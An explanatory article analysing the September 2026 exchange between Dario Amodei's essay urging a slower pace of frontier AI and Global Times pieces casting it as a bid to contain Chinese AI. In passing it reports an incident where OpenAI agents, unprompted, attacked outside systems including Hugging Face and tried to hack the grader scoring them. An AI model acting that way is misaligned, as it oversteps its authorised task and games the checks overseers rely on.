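# The Global Times' claim that Anthropic's 2026 call to slow AI was aimed at Chinese competition

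## Who said what in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He asked the companies that build the most capable AI systems to improve them more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. He also asked the US government to tighten its restrictions on China's access to American chips and models. Within two days the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded with a commentary and a long report that presented the appeal to safety as a pretext for holding back Chinese AI and protecting Anthropic's business. Amodei believes a worldwide slowdown will need China's cooperation, but the Chinese government has little reason to cooperate if it sees the safety argument as a way to hold back competitors. The exchange took place less than two weeks before President Donald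 Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, were due to meet, with AI among the likely topics.

### Anthropic and the Global Times

Amodei and other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company makes Claude, an AI assistant that individuals, businesses and government agencies use to write software, analyse data and do research. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic at a US Senate hearing in December 2025, called it the fourth-most valuable private company in the world. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay critical of Amodei, noted that by September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters running and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He judged that it was winning the race against OpenAI. Amodei describes the company's purpose as a "race to the top", in which AI developers compete on safety and a careful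 company can still succeed commercially.

The Global Times (环球时报, *Huanqiu Shibao*) belongs to the People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party. The Chinese edition, launched in 1993, is a popular tabloid with a strong interest in foreign affairs and a nationalist tone. The English edition, launched in 2009, is for readers abroad. Each edition publishes some material of its own. In this dispute, the best-known attack on Amodei was a short Chinese-language commentary, while the longer English report relied on interviews with Chinese experts. People's Daily Online, the parent company's website, reprinted the English report the same day.

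The party owns the Global Times, but the paper's editorials are not government policy. Party officials supervise the paper and can stop it from printing what they dislike, so an attack on a prominent American executive shortly before a summit presumably did not contradict the official line. But its editors can use much sharper language than diplomats do, and their editorials don't commit any ministry to anything. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, by contrast, answers journalists on behalf of the Chinese state. The ministry responded to the essay with a general call for cooperation and a warning against fearmongering, the Associated Press reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). This response was milder than the newspaper's.

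News reports disagree on whether the Global Times piece was an editorial or a commentary, which has some bearing on how much weight it deserves. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, calls it an editorial. *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, calls it a commentary. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, also calls it a commentary and adds that it circulated on the messaging service WeChat. The Global Times calls its formal editorials 社评 (*sheping*), and Suo Yanqi (索炎琦, 2026) quotes one from 23 July under that name in *美前国防官员撰文炒作"中国AI威胁"*, an article on the newspaper's Chinese website. Beijing Daily (北京日报), another party newspaper, reposted the full Chinese text of the September piece as *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本*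 (2026), roughly "Taking aim at Chinese AI: America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script". The repost credits the Global Times' social media account and has neither the editorial label nor an author's name. Beijing Daily may have dropped the label, but "commentary" is the safer word on this evidence.

### Terms used in the dispute

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and a model can drop out of this group within a year as stronger ones appear. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean limiting how fast frontier models improve. Companies would take more time to make each model safe, and outsiders would check that they had. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

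Compute is the computing power that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. It comes from data centres full of specialised chips, so a government that controls the supply of those chips has some control over who can build a frontier model. A company can also rent compute in another country over the internet. For that reason, Amodei asked Washington to act against remote access to data centres as well as chip smuggling, as Stan reports.

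The parties also disagree over how companies release their models. A closed model, such as Claude, stays on computers that its maker controls, and customers can use it only through the maker's service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and run or modify the model without asking its maker. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, is a Chinese example. Chinese sources usually call such models "open-source", a term that strictly also covers the code and data behind a model.

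Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of requests and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as widely accepted in the industry. American companies accept it when they apply it to their own models, but they object when a competitor distils their models without permission, which they call "adversarial distillation". According to the paper, the White House issued a memorandum against adversarial distillation in 2026, and both houses of Congress took up bills on it.

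Export controls here means US rules that restrict the sale abroad of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department has applied them broadly to China since October 2022. In June 2026 it extended its restrictions from hardware to AI models by requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts the episode. Anthropic has therefore been subject to such restrictions as well as advocating them.

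### The events of 12 to 24 September

The US and Chinese governments were already arguing about AI when Amodei published. On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale since late 2024. Hu Xijin (胡锡进, 2026), former editor-in-chief of the Global Times, lists the six in his column *美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域"拼命"的那股邪劲* as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected the accusation the next day. China's Commerce Ministry also rejected it.

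These statements are easy to mistake for replies to Amodei. Stan says the Commerce Ministry called his essay proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony", and cites the Global Times' English report. But the Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) dates the ministry's statement to some days before the essay and presents it as an answer to the distillation charges. Mao Ning spoke against distortions and smears of China on 11 September, also before Amodei published the essay.

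The main events then ran as follows:

- **12 September (Saturday).** Amodei published the essay. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, replied on the social network X within hours that "Dario is right", as the Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) records. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also agreed in public. He promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a company. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes his post.
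- **13 September (Sunday).** CBS News broadcast an interview with Amodei about a "speed limit" for AI. The Global Times' Chinese commentary was in circulation by late afternoon in Beijing, where Beijing Daily reposted it at 17:36. In the United States, Trump dismissed calls to slow AI down.
- **14 September (Monday).** The Global Times published its English report at six minutes past midnight, Beijing time. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, answered a question about the essay at the ministry's regular press conference. Just before the following midnight the newspaper added a second English article, Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.
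- **16 September (Wednesday).** The Global Times turned to the debate within the United States, in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. The day before, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had spoken against a moratorium on AI development.
- **18 September (Friday).** The newspaper published its investigation into the motives of American AI executives.
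- **24 September (Thursday).** This was the date for the meeting between Trump and Xi. The Russian state outlet Sputnik had the headline "Trump Welcomes Xi to White House" on its site that day, above *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article that repeated the argument of Qi's piece.

The Straits Times dates Trump's remarks to 14 September, but the Associated Press reports that he spoke on Sunday the 13th. Chen, quoting a Reuters report, also gives Sunday. The time difference between America and Asia probably explains the later date.

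Accounts of the CBS interview are similarly confused. According to the Reuters story, Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down. *AI"踩不踩刹车"，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), attributes that phrase to CNBC and notes that Amodei did not name China in the part of the interview that CBS released. He had named China repeatedly in the essay a day earlier, so the wording of the interview makes little difference.

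Guancha also lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the supporters of some form of slowdown or oversight. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was sceptical. The early support for Amodei thus came from the heads of competing AI companies, and the sceptics included people close to the US government as well as the Chinese press.

By 2 December, Amodei had published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

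### Where the parties differ

Amodei and the Global Times partly agree. The newspaper acknowledges that rapid progress in AI has brought safety risks and a danger of losing control of the technology, and it calls these a problem for all of humanity. Amodei wants governments to coordinate across political systems. They disagree about what Anthropic is trying to achieve. Nobody outside the company can observe its motives directly, but there is evidence on several of the disputed points.

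If Anthropic asked for restrictions on China long before Chinese models threatened its sales, fear of those models cannot be the whole explanation for its position in September 2026. The strength of its Chinese rivals also matters, since a company gains little from protection against competitors who are far behind. People disagree about who would benefit if Washington adopted the plan. Even if Amodei wrote in good faith, the plan could help American companies and leave Chinese developers worse off.

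Another test is whether Anthropic has slowed its own work and allowed outside checks, or has carried on as before while asking others for restraint. The last disagreement is over China's place in a slowdown. Amodei wants to preserve an American lead through restrictions and also seek an agreement with Beijing that inspectors could verify. The Global Times commentary calls it a delusion to pursue containment and global safety together.

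## Amodei's case for slowing AI while keeping a lead over China

Amodei's requests about China depend on a safety argument, which he opens with the benefits of AI. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he sees harm in delay, and he mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. He also writes that if careful companies didn't build AI, they might simply leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In the essay, which was 3,800 words long according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for slowing AI development to reduce risks*, he looks for a pace that avoids both this outcome and a reckless rush.

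### Why he wants to slow down now

The first of Amodei's two reasons for changing his position is that AI has become good enough to help build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A model writes code and runs experiments for the next model, which can do the same work better and faster. Amodei dates a sharp acceleration across the industry, including at Anthropic, to roughly the summer of 2026. If each generation arrives sooner than the last, people have less time to understand a model before its replacement is ready. He concludes that companies should pursue this kind of development "very carefully, if at all".

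His other reason is a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this, though as the head of a frontier company he sees models before the public does. He also asks other companies not to treat the incident as OpenAI's failure alone, since milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

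In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause giant AI experiments. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers had little dangerous behaviour to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

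The models of 2026 do show such behaviour, which makes them useful for research on alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims match what its developers intend. Amodei believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent the time on this research. This is a good reason to think extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023, but a weaker reason to think one or two years would be enough.

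As recently as January 2026, Amodei had a different objection to slowing down. He thought a slowdown was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on without restraint if democracies slowed, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, an introduction to a French translation of the essay. Better research opportunities don't answer that objection. Amodei needed a way for American companies to slow down without losing their lead to China, and his measures against China appear to be his answer.

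In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

### The three steps

Amodei proposes three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments worldwide. He adds that the steps need not happen strictly in that order and that some may be much harder than others.

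The evaluators would come from independent organisations such as METR, which tests AI models. They would report incidents and check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments. They would also help assess both the company's finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's reason for wanting outside evaluators on site. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator with lasting access could notice what the company had left out.

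This is the only step that Anthropic commits to alone, and Amodei asks governments to require it of other frontier companies. Altman matched the promise in a post, reproduced by Reece, which added that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Puel says Anthropic is the first AI developer to commit to such measures without waiting for others, but calls the measures modest. Evaluators can establish whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but Amodei relies on agreements with other companies and governments to bring about the slowdown itself.

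Amodei wants frontier companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and researchers to its competitors. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of both OpenAI and Anthropic who resigned that week, wrote in posts quoted by The Jerusalem Post that companies keep racing because each believes that "no one else will act responsibly". A shared limit would remove some of that pressure. Amodei says coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

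Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. He presumably has competition law in mind, since it generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. In his November essay, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

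The global step is the vaguest. The United States and other democratic governments would "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Amodei accepts that worldwide pacing will require China's participation. He describes China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities", a phrase the Global Times quotes. He presumably means among authoritarian countries, because the rest of his argument assumes that the United States is ahead.

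### Why the lead limits the slowdown

American companies could accept evaluators and agree on limits without China's help. But in a passage quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei says any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have "over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". If they slow down more than this, he argues, projects associated with the party will pull ahead.

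Amodei agrees with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, that China's taking the lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in full in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). One danger is a loss of control. Amodei writes that the Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". An AI system that escaped its developers' control would presumably threaten people in every country. The other danger is military, because even if the Chinese projects avoided such accidents, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

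Both parts of Amodei's case depend on assumptions that other writers dispute. Shultz, a journalist, objects that Amodei implies without evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. He also denies that American companies are carefully preventing the risks. That description fits poorly with Amodei's own account of the OpenAI incident and the milder ones at Anthropic. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that democracies need to keep up with China but asks how a better model would lead to military domination. Drones also require factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers, and a country can lead in models while trailing in several of these.

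### The measures against China

If the lead over China limits how much AI development can slow, a longer lead would allow a greater slowdown. Amodei therefore asks the US government and American companies to cooperate on restrictions, most of which concern compute or access to models.

On compute, Amodei first asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan quotes him. The equipment matters because a country that has it can eventually make its own advanced chips. He also wants a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, which would close two ways around the export controls.

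Restricting compute would not preserve the lead if Chinese companies could obtain the abilities of American models another way. Amodei therefore calls for action against "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries". Shultz considers distillation a commercial concern that Amodei has presented as a matter of national security. It could be both, because distillation shortens the American lead whatever Anthropic's motives are, and a crackdown would also protect Anthropic from competitors that train their models on Claude's outputs.

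Finally, Amodei wants to "strengthen security at the AI companies". The wording is general, but an obvious thing to protect is a model's weights (its trained parameters). Someone who stole a closed model's weights could run it without paying to train it, and could modify it as freely as an open-weight model. Better security would also protect against thieves with no connection to China, so this measure is the least specific to that country.

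Amodei believes that these steps, if the United States executes them well, would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Those 3-5 years are the period in which he expects AI to matter most geopolitically, and he does not say here how long the lead would be.

### How a longer lead would buy time

Restrictions on China could let American companies slow down without falling behind. For example, suppose American companies are six months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after a year. In that year the American companies make six months' worth of progress, so they gain six months for safety work, equal to their original lead.

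If restrictions held Chinese companies to three-quarters of their former speed, the lead would last two years instead of one, and American companies would gain a full year. If the restrictions halved Chinese progress too, the lead would not run out. These numbers are only illustrative, and they assume that catching up is no easier than leading, which distillation alone makes doubtful. But they show why Amodei can treat restrictions on China as part of a plan for slowing down. With a lead of only a few months, American companies could not gain the extra year or two he wants unless China slowed down too.

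Other supporters of pacing disagree on how much time the American lead can provide. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real US advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. On that view, a slowdown looks feasible, and export controls matter a great deal because they protect that advantage.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a research group, is more pessimistic in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If he is right about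 the time required, restrictions on China could allow a somewhat longer slowdown but could not replace China's consent.

### Whether a longer lead would make China negotiate

The restrictions might also serve as leverage, since a Chinese government that saw its companies falling further behind might prefer a limit on both countries to a race it was losing. This would connect the two halves of Amodei's plan more closely, but his own summary gives it little support. In November he described the global step as pursuing coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He does not present either policy as a means to the other. His wording also suggests that the controls would stay in place during any talks, whereas leverage usually involves offering to relax the pressure in return for an agreement.

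Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to encourage a deal that binds both sides. But he starts from the premise that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. This is a problem for Amodei, who says he wants to widen the lead. China would need some assurance that the lead was temporary, or some other benefit large enough to make up for it.

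China might also react by becoming more aggressive. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if they believed US companies were close to artificial general intelligence. He argues that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

Amodei's essay describes only an attempt at coordination and does not promise that China will agree. In the Sunday interview, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he accused the industry of lying for too long about the risks of AI and said, "We need to slow down." But under his rule, if China kept going and the restrictions failed to hold it back enough, American companies could slow down only until their lead was nearly gone. They would then have to speed up again, even if the safety work was unfinished.

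He was cautious about what the two governments could agree on. Shultz reports that Amodei said in the interview that he had "a hawkish position on China", and that the one agreement he thought probably achievable was a treaty against using AI to produce weapons for bioterrorism. "Even the Chinese don't want that," he said. Such a treaty would be easier to reach than a pacing agreement because neither country would have to give up a lead or accept second place. Both could also keep improving their models as fast as before.

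## The Global Times' case that the call is aimed at China

Between 13 and 18 September the Global Times published several articles on Amodei's essay that make three different charges. The first is that the essay's real purpose is to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The second is that Anthropic wants protection from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. The third is that the leading American companies want safety rules that lock in their lead and support their valuations. Any of these could be true without the others, but the newspaper's writers and experts often don't distinguish between them.

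### The text behind the "Cold War playbook" quotations

The containment charge comes from the Chinese-language commentary of 13 September. Readers outside China mostly know it through short quotations in Reuters and Associated Press reports, both of which called it an editorial. The text Beijing Daily reposted contains every phrase Reuters quoted, as well as the Associated Press's quotation about "containment provisions targeting China". "Cold War playbook" translates 冷战剧本 (literally the script of a Cold War play), and "silent AI Cold War" translates 静悄悄的AI冷战. The long passage in The Straits Times about "regulatory monopolies" and Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" follows a single Chinese sentence clause by clause. Stan gives the same headline for the commentary she found on WeChat, so the agencies' editorial and the WeChat commentary are the same piece.

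The Global Times published the September commentary without a byline or the label it normally puts on formal editorials. For example, the newspaper's *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026), from 22 July, has "Global Times editorial" in its headline and appears in the website's editorial section. Readers could reasonably take the unsigned commentary as the newspaper's view, but not as a formal statement of it.

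### The containment charge

The commentary begins with how the essay looks on the surface. It resembles a proposal against "involution" (内卷), a Chinese term for exhausting competition from which nobody gains, and a reasonable appeal for global safety. The writer then argues that this appearance is false. Written out as steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Amodei asks for a ban on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights against theft.
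2. He wants to widen the American lead in this way and then seek a joint slowdown with China, on conditions.
3. The dangers of AI threaten all of humanity, so a sincere safety plan would have countries govern the technology together.
4. Amodei's plan holds one country back instead.
5. Its real purpose is therefore to contain China and protect American dominance.

The restrictions and the wish for a longer lead come from Amodei's own essay, and he is open about wanting to slow China down. He wrote that the measures would do this, and he told CBS News that he was hawkish on China. The commentary also quotes him as writing that democracies must not be naive in dealing with Beijing. But it makes his plan sound more sequential than it is, since Amodei says that his steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order".

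People with very different politics have read the plan similarly. Hu Xijin (胡锡进, 2026), in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, accepts that Amodei has a real safety motive, but says he also has an open and strong aim of caging Chinese AI. Aboluowang, a Chinese-language site hostile to the Communist Party, reposted a report from the French broadcaster RFI, headlined, roughly, "He is out to destroy Beijing".

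The argument is weakest where it infers Amodei's motives from his requests. Someone who cared only about American dominance would ask for these restrictions, but so would someone who wanted time for safety work and feared that China would overtake the United States during a slowdown. It would help to know whether he would give up some of the restrictions in return for verifiable limits on Chinese AI. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests he might not, since it combines talks with "holding the line on export controls", which somewhat supports the newspaper's case.

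The commentary also makes an argument that doesn't depend on motives. It describes China as one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI in the world, and says that excluding it from the industry would raise the costs of trial and error and the risk of losing control of AI, which would defeat the purpose of controlling the pace. The writer doesn't explain how this would happen. One plausible way is that two separate industries would each have to discover the same faults, learning little from each other's accidents.

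Amodei accepts part of this, since he writes that worldwide pacing will need China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese observer of telecoms and technology policy, told the Global Times that this makes Amodei's argument "biased and contradictory", because he also wants restrictions that would widen the lead over China. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, made a similar point to the Associated Press. If the United States restricts China's access to compute while asking it to cooperate on safety, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" This is the strongest part of the newspaper's case, because Amodei would need to answer it even if he were completely sincere.

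The accusation that he wants to shut China out of global AI governance is less convincing. The commentary compares his plan to the "Silicon Peace" initiative (Pax Silica), a US-led partnership on technology supply chains that leaves China out, but it also reports that he would seek negotiations with Beijing. The headline of RFI's *他存心置北京于死地* (2026) likens the talks he proposed to the Cold War's strategic arms limitation talks, which were direct negotiations between the two rivals. The newspaper could more fairly object that China would enter such talks after the restrictions had weakened it, and would have little say over rules that democracies had already agreed on.

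### The competition charge

The English report of 14 September moves from American power to Anthropic's business. Its main witness is Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Her argument, with one step that she leaves unstated, is:

1. Chinese open-source models are challenging Anthropic's closed models on cost, performance and their following among developers.
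2. Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced American models and technology.
3. Such restrictions would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors.
4. He therefore advocates them to protect his company's advantage.

Amodei's essay directly supports only the second of these, through its requests on chips and distillation. The state of competition is a factual question about the market, and his essay is not an authority on it. The conclusion is an inference about motive, and a company can benefit from a policy it supports for other reasons.

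Amodei's mention of commercial advantage shows that he was thinking about the commercial effects of his plan. But he was writing about companies that slow down together and want to avoid losing out as a result, which is a more modest aim than weakening Chinese competitors.

Xiao's claim is also more cautious than the report's headline, which says commercial interests drove the proposed curbs. She said Amodei's remarks reflected "multiple considerations, including commercial ones". Xiang, in the same report, said some American officials also want to contain Chinese AI to preserve the US lead. Those officials can hold that view without needing to protect Anthropic's sales, so Amodei might also hold it for reasons other than sales.

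Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI (AI for robots and other physical machines) at an institute in Shenzhen, has a different commercial explanation. Liu, who once worked with Amodei, told the newspaper that technology companies gain in the short term from making AI sound stronger, stranger and more dangerous than it is. If people come to believe that AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company starts to look like "strategic infrastructure". Governments then pay it more attention, new competitors find it harder to enter the industry, and investors value it more highly. In his view, talk of a Chinese threat serves American geopolitical aims and also raises the companies' valuations.

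This explanation would apply even if Chinese models were no threat to Anthropic, so it gives little support to Xiao's explanation. It also concerns incentives, which can give us reason to check a warning but can't show that it's false. One of Amodei's two main reasons for slowing down is an incident at a competitor, OpenAI, and his essay links to a METR investigation of it, so readers can check part of his case without relying on Anthropic. Liu himself warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

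The Global Times also draws on Western media, sometimes loosely. It says The Atlantic, an American magazine, "raised similar questions" about Amodei's intentions. But the sentences it quotes describe how other people would react. Sceptics would see a marketing pitch, and those who want faster AI development would see an attempt by established companies to control access to the technology. The quotations show that Americans made such criticisms too, but not that the magazine agreed with them.

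### The rule-setting charge

Four days later, the newspaper accused the leading American AI companies of wanting to write the industry's rules for their own benefit. The Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) presents itself as an investigation into why executives who had recently championed AI were now asking to slow it down. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies were trying to turn "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". They would go from being "racers" to being "rule-setters". Liu Dian, of Fudan University's China Institute, explained how the barriers would work. Together they argue that:

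1. More safety testing, outside audits and other compliance requirements would cost every company money.
2. Established leaders can absorb these costs, while smaller companies and later entrants would struggle.
3. Common safety rules would therefore slow the leaders' competitors more than the leaders.
4. The leaders are asking for such rules while continuing to expand.
5. Their purpose is to make a temporary lead permanent.

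The economic part of this argument is sound, though limited. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a newcomer with $200 million would spend 25%. The newspaper cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in his theory of regulatory capture that an industry will often welcome regulation and shape it to its advantage. Amodei does want binding rules, since he asks governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies.

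But his proposal is about frontier companies, and a small company well behind them might not have to host evaluators. The cost would matter most to a company just reaching the frontier, so much would depend on where lawmakers set the threshold and whether the costs rose with a company's size. Liu Dian's comments don't settle either question.

The investigation uses the leaders' conduct as evidence that they are insincere. The newspaper argues that if a company truly believed development should slow down, "its behavior would match", and points to Anthropic's planned share offering and large computing contracts. These are public facts, but whether they reveal Anthropic's motive is open to argument. Amodei's plan relies on companies slowing down together, so a company that believed in it might keep expanding until others agreed, just as a company that never intended to slow down would.

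This charge is also the least specific to China. American safety rules would apply first to companies in the United States, including start-ups that compete with Anthropic. Liang Huaixin, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, connects the charge to China through Amodei's other requests, on chips and distillation. She told the newspaper that they show a desire to preserve the American advantage and "clear competitive obstacles for global expansion". Her argument therefore depends on the containment and competition charges. If those failed, the rule-setting charge would be only that Amodei is protecting Anthropic from new competitors in any country.

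The experts may also not be fully independent of the newspaper. Wang Peng, of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, says in the investigation that China, as "the world's largest and most open supplier" in the global AI ecosystem, is no longer a variable that others can exclude. The unsigned commentary, published five days earlier, has almost the same sentence, but describes China as only one of the largest and most open suppliers. Wang may have contributed to the commentary or repeated a line from it, or the newspaper's staff may have reused their own wording. The overlap is a reason not to count the two passages as separate support for the same point.

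### Why the newspaper dismissed the American debate

Many American politicians rejected Amodei's call, but in the newspaper on 16 September, Qi cited Chinese experts who said that both supporters and opponents of a slowdown were trying to contain China and preserve American dominance. Qi reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because the United States would lose its competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they made, but also wanted to stay ahead.

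There is good evidence for part of this case. Johnson gave China as a reason not to slow down, and Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, said that both camps treat competition in AI as key to whether American global hegemony can continue. Zhou Mi, a researcher on international trade, attributed this to a zero-sum assumption among Americans that any country that gets ahead will push them down.

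Still, Amodei and Johnson disagree about whether American companies should slow down, even if both want America to stay ahead. The argument also makes the containment charge very hard to disprove, because it treats Americans as containing China whether they support a slowdown or oppose it.

Another difficulty with this case is that a real slowdown by American companies would, by itself, help Chinese developers catch up. A call for one makes sense as a way to contain China only if the restrictions on China more than make up for the lost speed, or if the American companies don't mean to slow down. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, thinks they don't. "No company will actually slow down," he told Qi, adding that they all want others to slow down while they keep running. Amodei would give the first explanation, since he expects the restrictions to widen the lead. People can test Ma's claim against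 what the companies go on to do.

### What the newspaper passes over

The commentary lists Amodei's measures against China but doesn't mention embedded evaluators or limits on American companies, the parts of his plan that would constrain Anthropic and its American competitors. The evaluators are the only part that Anthropic promised to carry out alone. A reader who knew only the commentary would think the plan consisted of restrictions on China, followed by talks.

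The Global Times' investigation of 18 September reports that Altman would adopt "similar steps" to Amodei's, but does not explain there what those steps were. In it, Liu Dian mentions outside audits only as a cost to smaller companies. The investigation also says that Amodei wants to bring China under "similar restrictions" on the pace of development, which implies that American companies would accept such restrictions too. Evaluators could help test the newspaper's suspicion by reporting whether a company that promised to slow down was doing so.

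The Global Times also says little about why Amodei became alarmed. The commentary mentions only a wish to avoid losing control of the technology. Amodei describes OpenAI's agents attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. According to RFI, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The newspaper's report of 14 September quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, but about the success of Chinese open-weight models, not the break-in.

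That report changes Amodei's meaning more directly by shortening a quotation. It quotes him on China having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities" but omits the preceding words "the autocratic country with", which the Associated Press includes. Amodei was comparing China only with other autocracies. The newspaper also counted 12 mentions of China in the essay, about one for every 300 words. That shows that China matters to his argument, but not whether it matters more to him than safety.

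### The same charges before the essay

Chinese state media had been making similar accusations for months. On 22 July, a Global Times editorial responded to a New York Times commentary that said Americans treated advanced AI like nuclear weapons, while China treated it more like nuclear energy. The editorial blamed a "technological Cold War mentality" for American export controls on chips and for tighter access to frontier models. It accused people in the United States of believing that only a technological monopoly could make them safe. It also acknowledged that AI has risks and said countries should manage them through openness and shared governance. The editorial appeared seven weeks before Amodei's essay and doesn't discuss him or Anthropic, but it contains most of the newspaper's later containment accusation.

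Other state outlets published similar criticism that summer. Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026) complained in July that some American politicians had made AI "deeply politicized". In August, China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) objected to unsupported American claims that Beijing was behind local opposition to data centres.

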